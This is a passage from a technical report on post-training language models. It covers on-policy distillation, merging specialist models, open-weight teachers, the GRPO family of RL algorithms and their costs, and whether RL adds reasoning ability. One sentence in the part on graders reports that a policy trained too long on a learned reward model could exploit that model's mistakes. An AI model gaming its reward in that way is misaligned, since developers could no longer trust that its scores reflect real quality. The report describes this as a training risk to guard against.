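| First SFT, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| More SFT, to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| On-policy distillation, 77,000 prompts | 70% | 8.4 × 10^19 | 8.2 × 10^19 |

On-policy distillation used 9 times less compute than further SFT if someone else had already generated the traces, and about 30 times less if the compute for generating them is counted. Scoring parallelises well, so the 9-fold saving is closer to 18-fold when measured in chip time.

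These ratios leave out the first round of SFT. The figures for further SFT appear to cover only the additional 1.6 million prompts, since they are four times those for the first 400,000. Including the first round in the totals for both methods lowers the ratios to between 3.4 and 4.4. Thinking Machines also extrapolated the result of the larger SFT from smaller runs instead of running it. It took the RL result from Alibaba and estimated that RL would take about as much compute as the additional SFT. The evidence for a saving is convincing, especially given Alibaba's measurements, but the factor of 30 is a best case.

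The choice of teacher probably helped too. Thinking Machines based its compute figures on Qwen3-32B but actually used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which did slightly better. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's post-trained version of the student's base model, so the two shared the same size, tokenizer and pretraining. A developer using a teacher from another family is unlikely to get such a close match.

Most of the remaining compute goes to generating the student's text. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds on two Nvidia B200 chips. Replacing that teacher with three models, one of them twice its size, lengthened the step by only 20%.

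### Merging several specialists

In 2026, on-policy distillation also became a common way to combine models that a developer had trained for different subjects. RL for one skill often damages another. Training on all subjects at once can pull the parameters in conflicting directions, and training on them one after another makes the result depend on the order, as *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* points out. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that, for a medical model, even careful balancing of subjects did not easily produce good results across all of them.

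Xiaomi named the solution multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). After SFT, Xiaomi trained specialist models in separate RL runs for areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. A single student model then wrote responses to prompts from every area, and the specialist for each prompt's area scored each response token by token.

The next table gives some of Xiaomi's results. For each test, the best teacher is the available model that scored highest. HMMT is a mathematics competition, SWE-bench Verified tests programming on real software problems, and BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web.

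| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests that Xiaomi reports, usually by less than a point. These results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's, and on a creative-writing test its score fell by almost four points.

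Merging takes little training once the specialists exist. KMed-31B's developers, who used a variant of the method, ran 100 steps with 512 responses each, or 51,200 responses in total. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B also used 512 responses per step but took over 10,000 steps. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because the search for good responses had already happened when KMed's specialists were trained. Adding more teachers also takes little extra compute. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, so the compute for scoring doesn't depend on how many there are. The developers kept one specialist on the chips at a time and swapped in the others from ordinary memory.

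The method spread quickly. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found forms of it in DeepSeek-V4 and in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten teachers. Z.ai's GLM-5 used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore abilities that later RL had weakened. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi team as another user.

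Developers may not need on-policy distillation to merge specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text did just as well, and combining the specialists' parameters without further training recovered most of the gains. In the paper's own experiments on models that handle both images and text, combining parameters closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists. On-policy distillation then closed part of the remaining gap.

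Most of these projects use the developer's own models as teachers. According to Hugging Face's article, these teachers are usually the same size as the student and share its base model. MOPD is therefore mainly a way for a company to get more out of its own RL. It helps a follower catch up because the recipe is public, but only to the extent that the leaders don't already have a method as good.

### Why open weights share a company's post-training

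A model's weights contain the results of all its training, including post-training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says Moonshot released the post-trained version of the model, which came out in early 2026, so that others could refine and deploy it. Anyone who downloads it gets the benefit of Moonshot's RL without building the training problems, running the RL or paying for the failed attempts. They can use the model as it is, train it further, collect as many traces from it as they want or have it score a student's tokens. Moonshot can't cut off their access later, as a company selling access to a closed model can.

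Running such a teacher still takes powerful hardware. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*.

The larger limitation is that the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. In a July 2026 comparison by Thinking Machines, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest open-weight score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, at 62.1%. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 40.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%, both without tools. Developers trying to catch up can therefore get token-level scores only from weaker teachers, since the strongest models provide text at most. On-policy distillation can bring many developers up to the level of the best open-weight model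 with little compute, but some developer must first reach that level by other means.

### American developers and Chinese open models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them. Thinking Machines' distillation experiments relied on Alibaba's models for the student, the teacher and the traces. NVIDIA hosts Kimi K2.5 for developers and provides software for fine-tuning it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, and China also cites this practice in its reply to accusations of copying. Chinese models overtook American ones in total use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* (董), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenRouter's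 customers can switch models easily, so its figures may not reflect the wider market.

The best-documented case of an American company training on a Chinese model's outputs is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. It says that part of the design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, and that post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on data generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines has also worked on token-level scoring, but it doesn't report using Kimi K2.5 to score tokens, only to generate training text.

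The SFT on this data came before RL and prepared Inkling for it, although Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) said the company used the data in the "final training phase", which could suggest a finishing touch. Thinking Machines says the SFT took a small fraction of the compute and that most went to RL, with more than 30 million attempts. But compute is a poor measure of what the borrowed data contributed, since training s1 on a thousand traces for 26 minutes nearly doubled its AIME score. Thinking Machines reports steady gains throughout the RL run but gives no results for a version of Inkling trained without the borrowed data, so outsiders can't separate the two contributions.

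Inkling's scores are close to Kimi K2.5's on reasoning and higher on several tests of practical work. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Inkling scored 29.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 29.4%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 51.3%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Inkling on both, at 35.9% and 71.3%. Thinking Machines, itself a follower, acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed.

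Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, a second-generation model, in November 2026. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's gains to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and one large RL run. The company initially withheld the weights and planned to publish them the following week, after outside safety tests.

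## GRPO and the published methods that followed it

A follower that wants to surpass the best teacher model available to it needs RL, but it can use published methods instead of inventing its own. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a version of OpenAI's older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less compute, and other developers have been publishing corrections to GRPO since.

### PPO and its value model

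RL researchers call the model in training the policy. Because a batch of attempts is expensive to generate, developers like to update the policy several times on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often changed the policy so much that it stopped working. PPO limits the change by tracking how far each action's probability has moved. In a language model, each token is an action, and the ratio for token y_t after prompt x is:

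ρ_t = P_new(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) / P_old(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

P_old is the policy that wrote the attempt, and P_new is the policy after the updates so far. Training maximises the average of this quantity over all tokens:

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

A_t is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected at that token. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective further if the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.4 if the advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the two terms, training still corrects a probability that has moved the wrong way.

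Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε set to 0.2, compared with −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

To calculate the advantage, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest setting, the advantage at each token is the reward the attempt received minus the value model's prediction at that point.

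Value models are poorly suited to training language models with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and that it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward typically arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning traces make these predictions harder, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

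### How GRPO replaces the value model

GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the expectation. Shao and colleagues have the policy write G answers to each question, score them, and give every token in answer i the same advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Training then maximises this objective, averaged over all questions:

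J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i,t ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the number of answers in the group, and i numbers them from 1 to G.
- o_i is answer i, |o_i| is its length in tokens, and t is a position within it.
- R_i is the score of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores.
- ρ_i,t is PPO's probability ratio for token t of answer i, and ε sets the clipping range.
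- D_i,t is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, usually the model from before RL.
- β sets how heavily drift counts against the policy.

The drift estimate for a token is P_ref/P_new − ln(P_ref/P_new) − 1. It is zero when the reference model and the policy give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model's probability is 0.5 and the policy's is 0.25, the estimate is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. Averaged over the policy's own text, the estimate equals the reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, but here it is used only to limit the policy's drift from the reference model, not to teach the policy anything new.

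Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

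| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a large boost to a rare success and a large penalty to a rare failure. But when all eight answers in a group are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then provides no training signal, although it took as much compute to generate as any other.

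On hard problems, a group of sampled answers often contains no correct one. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of this is 85% for a group of 16 answers and 53% for a group of 64.

### What dropping the value model saves

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 32-billion-parameter policy therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte chips can hold. A value model of the same size needs the same amount again, and training it takes roughly as much arithmetic as training the policy. GRPO does without the value model, which saves that memory and arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate or score answers.

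DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at first, mostly because of one setting, λ, which controls how much of the final result reaches earlier tokens directly. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, the share shrinks by 5% per token, so less than 1% reaches a token 100 places before the end. With λ = 1, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less compute and less tuning, which matter most to a developer with few chips.

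Because of this simplicity, GRPO can't identify the step where a long answer went wrong, whereas an accurate value model could.

### From DeepSeekMath to R1

Shao and colleagues first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with about 144,000 questions and a trained reward model to score the answers. This training raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. When the model answered the same question several times, RL made its most common answer more likely to be correct but didn't raise the chance that at least one answer was correct. Shao and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, without improving its underlying ability.

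R1-Zero used the same basic method with very different settings:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Scoring | Trained reward model | Fixed rules for correctness and format |
| Drift penalty β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the policy close to its starting point. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and both accuracy and answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The earlier gains were modest, perhaps partly because a limit of 1,024 tokens left no room for the long traces that R1-Zero learned to write.

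For R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. A token's probability could therefore grow 11-fold before clipping took effect, and there was no lower limit. DeepSeek found that smaller values stopped the model from learning from many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones could make training unstable.

### DAPO's fixes for long reasoning traces

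Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B. With plain GRPO they reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. *DAPO* (2025) describes how they raised this to 50% by adding five changes one at a time:

| Change | Fault it corrects | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning got a penalty for being long | 36 |
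| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | Unlikely tokens gained probability too slowly | 38 |
| Phase in a length penalty near the limit | The model had no warning before the cutoff | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | These groups taught the model nothing | 50 |

The clipping change addresses entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on so few tokens that all its answers to a question look alike. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 in one round of generation, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. At that rate, the less likely token needs at least 22 rounds to reach 0.5, compared with at least 16 under a limit of 1.28. The researchers kept the lower limit unchanged because loosening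 it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer earns +1, so a correct answer that reaches the limit receives a total reward of zero.

Dynamic sampling, which replaces the uninformative groups, brought the largest gain. The software keeps generating answers until it has a full batch of groups that contain both correct and wrong ones. Without this step, the useful part of each batch shrinks as the policy improves, because the policy answers more questions correctly on every attempt.

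The DAPO run beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps. Both runs used 512 answers per step, so the step counts are a reasonable comparison of training, but they leave out the answers that DAPO generated and discarded. The DAPO paper argues that these add little time, because each round has to wait for its longest answers anyway, but they still take compute. The table also shows the changes added in one particular order, and dynamic sampling might have gained less if it had been added first.

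### Dr. GRPO and the growth of wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in the GRPO formula. One comes from dividing by answer length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. Each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty, so training favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favours shorter ones.

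The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers with eight correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles each advantage. With only one correct, it is 0.24, so the division multiplies each advantage by about four. Questions that the model nearly always answers correctly or nearly always answers incorrectly therefore carry extra weight.

Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right") drops both divisions. In the group of eight above, correct answers would get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. In the paper's experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without reducing accuracy. The main benefit is that the model uses fewer tokens, both during training and afterwards. The paper's full recipe brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that score reflects the choice of base model and training problems as well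 as the corrected formula.

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's lengthening answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha!" in the output of DeepSeek-V3's base model, before any RL. Several popular open-source versions of PPO, some older than GRPO, had the same bias because their developers averaged over answer length, which PPO's formula does not do.

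The choice of base model can also make a recipe look better than it is. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8% with the usual prompt of four worked examples and 38.2% with only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions paired with answers in its pretraining text. Many published recipes, including DAPO, use Qwen2.5 models, so a developer using a different base model may see smaller gains.

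### GSPO and the size of the unit

GRPO scores whole answers but clips individual tokens. Alibaba's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, applies both to the whole answer. It replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean:

s_i = (ρ_i,1 × ρ_i,2 × … × ρ_i,|o_i|)^(1/|o_i|)

For a correct answer of four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, GRPO would clip the first ratio to 1.2 and leave the others unchanged. GSPO multiplies the ratios to get 1.08, takes the fourth root, and gives all four tokens a ratio of 1.02.

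Averaging helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small update can send a token through different parameters and abruptly change that token's probability, even though the answer as a whole is about as likely as before. Alibaba reports that GSPO is more stable and efficient than GRPO and performs better, particularly for these models, and credits it with much of the improvement in its later Qwen3 models.

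GSPO also simplifies the software. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. With GRPO, developers typically run every answer through the training program again to recompute its probabilities consistently. Alibaba says GSPO can skip this step and use the generating program's probabilities directly, because small differences matter less when averaged over a whole answer.

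Alibaba's explanation for the improvement may be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares learning curves for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight on each answer, and the curves mostly overlap. The researchers think that the weighting hardly matters and that GSPO works because it clips whole answers, which keeps updates small. They call this conclusion preliminary, and it rests on one model and one set of mathematics problems.

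GSPO uses one ratio for every token in an answer, so it doesn't distinguish a token whose probability changed a lot from one whose probability barely changed. Some later methods try to recover that detail. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines ratios for tokens and whole answers, and notes that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits that can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) divides a trace into segments according to how uncertain the model was at each point. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) instead keeps GSPO's whole-answer ratio and corrects for the effect of answer length.

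Researchers have also combined GRPO with distillation. The 2026 survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes hybrids that add a teacher's signal to the GRPO update while still training for reward, as well as versions for models that use tools over many turns. GRPO remains in wide use, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 review.

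### CISPO and the limits of scaling

MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) to fix another problem with clipping. When a token in a correct answer passes PPO's upper limit, it stops contributing to the update. This is most likely to happen to tokens that started out improbable, such as a "however" or "wait" that turns a failing solution around. DAPO's higher limit only delays the problem. CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps the token in the update. If a token's ratio reaches 2 and the limit is 1.2, the token contributes nothing under GRPO but counts with a weight of 1.2 under CISPO.

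With so many variants, a developer needs to know which ones still help in a long training run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added the study, gives the curve its researchers fitted to each run:

r(C) = r_0 + (A − r_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

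Here r(C) is the model's performance after C units of RL compute, and r_0 is its starting performance. A is the level that performance approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. With B at 2, it would reach 56% after 30,000 GPU-hours but still never pass 60%.

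The study found that recipes differ in the final performance they can reach as well as in how quickly they approach it. Choices such as how to average the loss, how to normalise advantages and how to order training problems mostly affect speed. Some of the changes in DAPO and both of those in Dr. GRPO are of this kind, so they may save compute without making the final model much better. Longer answers and larger batches raise the achievable performance but slow early progress, so a developer that judges them by a short trial could reject the better choice.

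Using a larger model helps most. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters needed a sixth of the RL compute to match the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model, and then passed it. This comparison excludes pretraining compute.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which builds on GRPO and uses CISPO's form of clipping. They ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and performance closely followed the curve they had fitted to the early part of the run. Developers with little compute benefit most from such forecasts, because they can drop a weak recipe before paying for the full run.

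### What the published recipes leave out

A published recipe nearly always includes the objective and the main settings, and sometimes includes the code. DAPO is unusually complete because its developers released both their training code, built on the open-source framework verl, and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. They had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asks for a + b + c. A program can then check answers without having to recognise different ways of writing the same formula.

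The DAPO paper says that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's paper on R1 both concealed key details. The DAPO team's first attempt used the same base model and the same named algorithm as DeepSeek but scored 17 points lower, which suggests how much the missing details can matter. DeepSeek has since expanded its paper to include many of the settings, such as the unusual clipping range.

Training problems are harder to share than settings. DeepSeek reports training R1 with RL on 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Other developers still have to find or write their own problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for their models.

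Each problem also needs a grader. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them. For 7,655 competition programming problems without public tests, it had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed. Writing and general conversation have no such tests, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more training on them the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

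Papers tend to describe infrastructure without supplying it. DeepSeek's RL system has separate modules for generating answers, running the reward and reference models, checking answers by rule, and training. It runs the slow rule-based checks while other work continues and moves idle models out of chip memory. Developers trying to catch up can start from open frameworks such as verl, but they still have to make everything work on their own chips and at their own model's size.

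Failed runs get the least attention in the published work. DAPO's table lists five changes, all of which helped. The scaling study is valuable partly because it compares many alternatives, including weaker ones. Its experiments took almost three times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together, and would cost over $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

OpenAI published PPO in full in 2017 but kept o1's training method secret. GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all came from Chinese companies and their academic partners. Developers with less compute are therefore learning RL methods largely from one another.

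## What followers achieved with the published recipes, and at what cost

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described how it had trained the model. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delays were longer than these dates suggest.

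After R1, developers began to publish complete recipes. The table covers four of them, from the Chinese company StepFun with Tsinghua University, from MiniMax, from the Allen Institute for AI (an American non-profit), and from a group of mostly American universities.

| Model | Date | Starting point | Training effort | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | February–March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B base model | RL with about 9.8 million answers | MMLU-Pro: 55.1 → 74.4 |
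| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | $534,700 for RL alone | AIME 2024: 83.3 partway through RL → 86.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Late 2025 | None (new base model) | $2.75 million, then about $226,000 of further RL | AIME 2024: 4.6 for the previous generation → 80.6 |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | June 2026 | Qwen3-32B | SFT on 100,000 examples | Average of seven agent tests: 22.8 → 44.8 |

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

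StepFun's team released a first version of its recipe (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) on 18 February 2025, about a month after R1, and later published a fuller account in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained without traces from a teacher model. It chose PPO over GRPO, set λ to 1, dropped the drift penalty, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The method's success fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO had performed poorly mainly because of how λ was set. The conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* adds that the value model learned to assign lower values to repetitive text, which GRPO can't do within an answer.

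The model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, each about a point or less above DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers (64 to each of 128 problems), compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over 1,200 steps, they used about 9.8 million answers, nearly twice DeepSeek's total of just over 5 million. They also had to train a value model, so the run may well have used more compute than DeepSeek's. The project's code page, *Open Reasoner Zero*, gives instructions for starting the run on 16 machines.

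Smaller models gained less. With the same recipe, a 7B model reached 17.9% on AIME, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's distilled student of that size, and a 1.5B model reached 3.5%, compared with 28.9%. Much of the difference at 7B comes from the starting model. DeepSeek's student began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and RL alone raised that same model to 43.3% in the Dr. GRPO study.

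Other teams ran RL on models already trained on a teacher's reasoning traces. Hu and colleagues contrast their approach with such projects, including DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model whose developers announced that it surpassed o1-preview. Several of the same developers then made DeepCoder-14B by running RL on DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These models' scores reflect R1's traces as well as the later RL.

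### What MiniMax-M1 and Olmo 3 cost

MiniMax's $534,700 covers only the rent for the 512 H800 chips used in three weeks of RL. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the company had first continued pretraining its MiniMax-Text-01 model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter per token, this took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is 1.4 million chip-hours, or about $2.9 million at $2 an hour, roughly five times the cost of the RL. Neither figure includes the original pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01.

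MiniMax then fine-tuned the model on long reasoning traces, without naming their source. During RL on creative writing and other tasks with no correct answer, it collected responses from "various internal and external models" and selected one as a reference. M1 received a reward of 1 for beating the reference and −1 for doing worse. The external models could have been open-weight ones whose licences allow this, so the practice doesn't show that MiniMax broke anyone's terms.

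M1 scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 and 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of R1's 79.8% and 49.2%. It trailed OpenAI's o3, which scored 91.6% and 69.1% in MiniMax's comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, M1 scored 8.4% and o3 scored 20.3%.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for a whole budget, because the Allen Institute released the data, code and intermediate models from every stage. The first Olmo 3 32B reasoning model took 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. The other nine were spent on SFT on synthetic reasoning traces, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL, which took about five days. After releasing this model, the team continued the RL for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

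Olmo 3.1 Think nearly matches Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, at 80.6% against 80.8%, but trails it on GPQA's science questions, at 57.5% against 67.3%. The previous 32B Olmo, an ordinary instruction-following model, scored 4.6% on AIME. RL explains only part of that gain, because the newer model also used different pretraining data and distillation.

### Recipes for agents

In 2026, open recipes began to cover agents, models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that outsiders needed such a recipe because DeepSeek's paper on V4 has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training but only two paragraphs on its training data.

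Their recipe is distillation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a teacher model, usually Z.ai's GLM-4.7, attempts computer tasks and a student model trains on recordings of the attempts. Training on 100,000 recordings raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The trained model averaged 44.8% across seven tests, about four percentage points more than the best earlier model with open training data. Companies that keep their data private have done better. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

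The choice of tasks mattered most. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, each with 10,000 recordings, and the 8B student models trained on them solved between 0% and 32% of a sample of SWE-bench problems. Having a language model add constraints to the tasks or make them harder did not reliably improve results. Selecting tasks that drew long responses from GPT-5 added about three points.

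Two earlier agent models trained from Qwen3-32B with RL averaged only about 27% on the same seven tests, four points above Qwen3-32B itself. Each was trained on about 4,500 examples, so these results don't allow a fair comparison of the training methods. At the 8B size, Raoof and colleagues got their best average by fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts and then running RL.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

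A model that scores higher after RL may have learned to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. In the second case, RL can't take a follower's model much beyond what its base model can already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. The model answers each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one answer is correct. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, the chance of success in k tries is:

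pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 6%. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, which raises its pass@1 to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, for a pass@256 of 99.7%, while the RL-trained model still solves only the first, for a pass@256 of 50%. RL has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

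Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with one try in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already write them.

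Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked six AIME problems that the base model had rarely solved, and five had at least one properly reasoned solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

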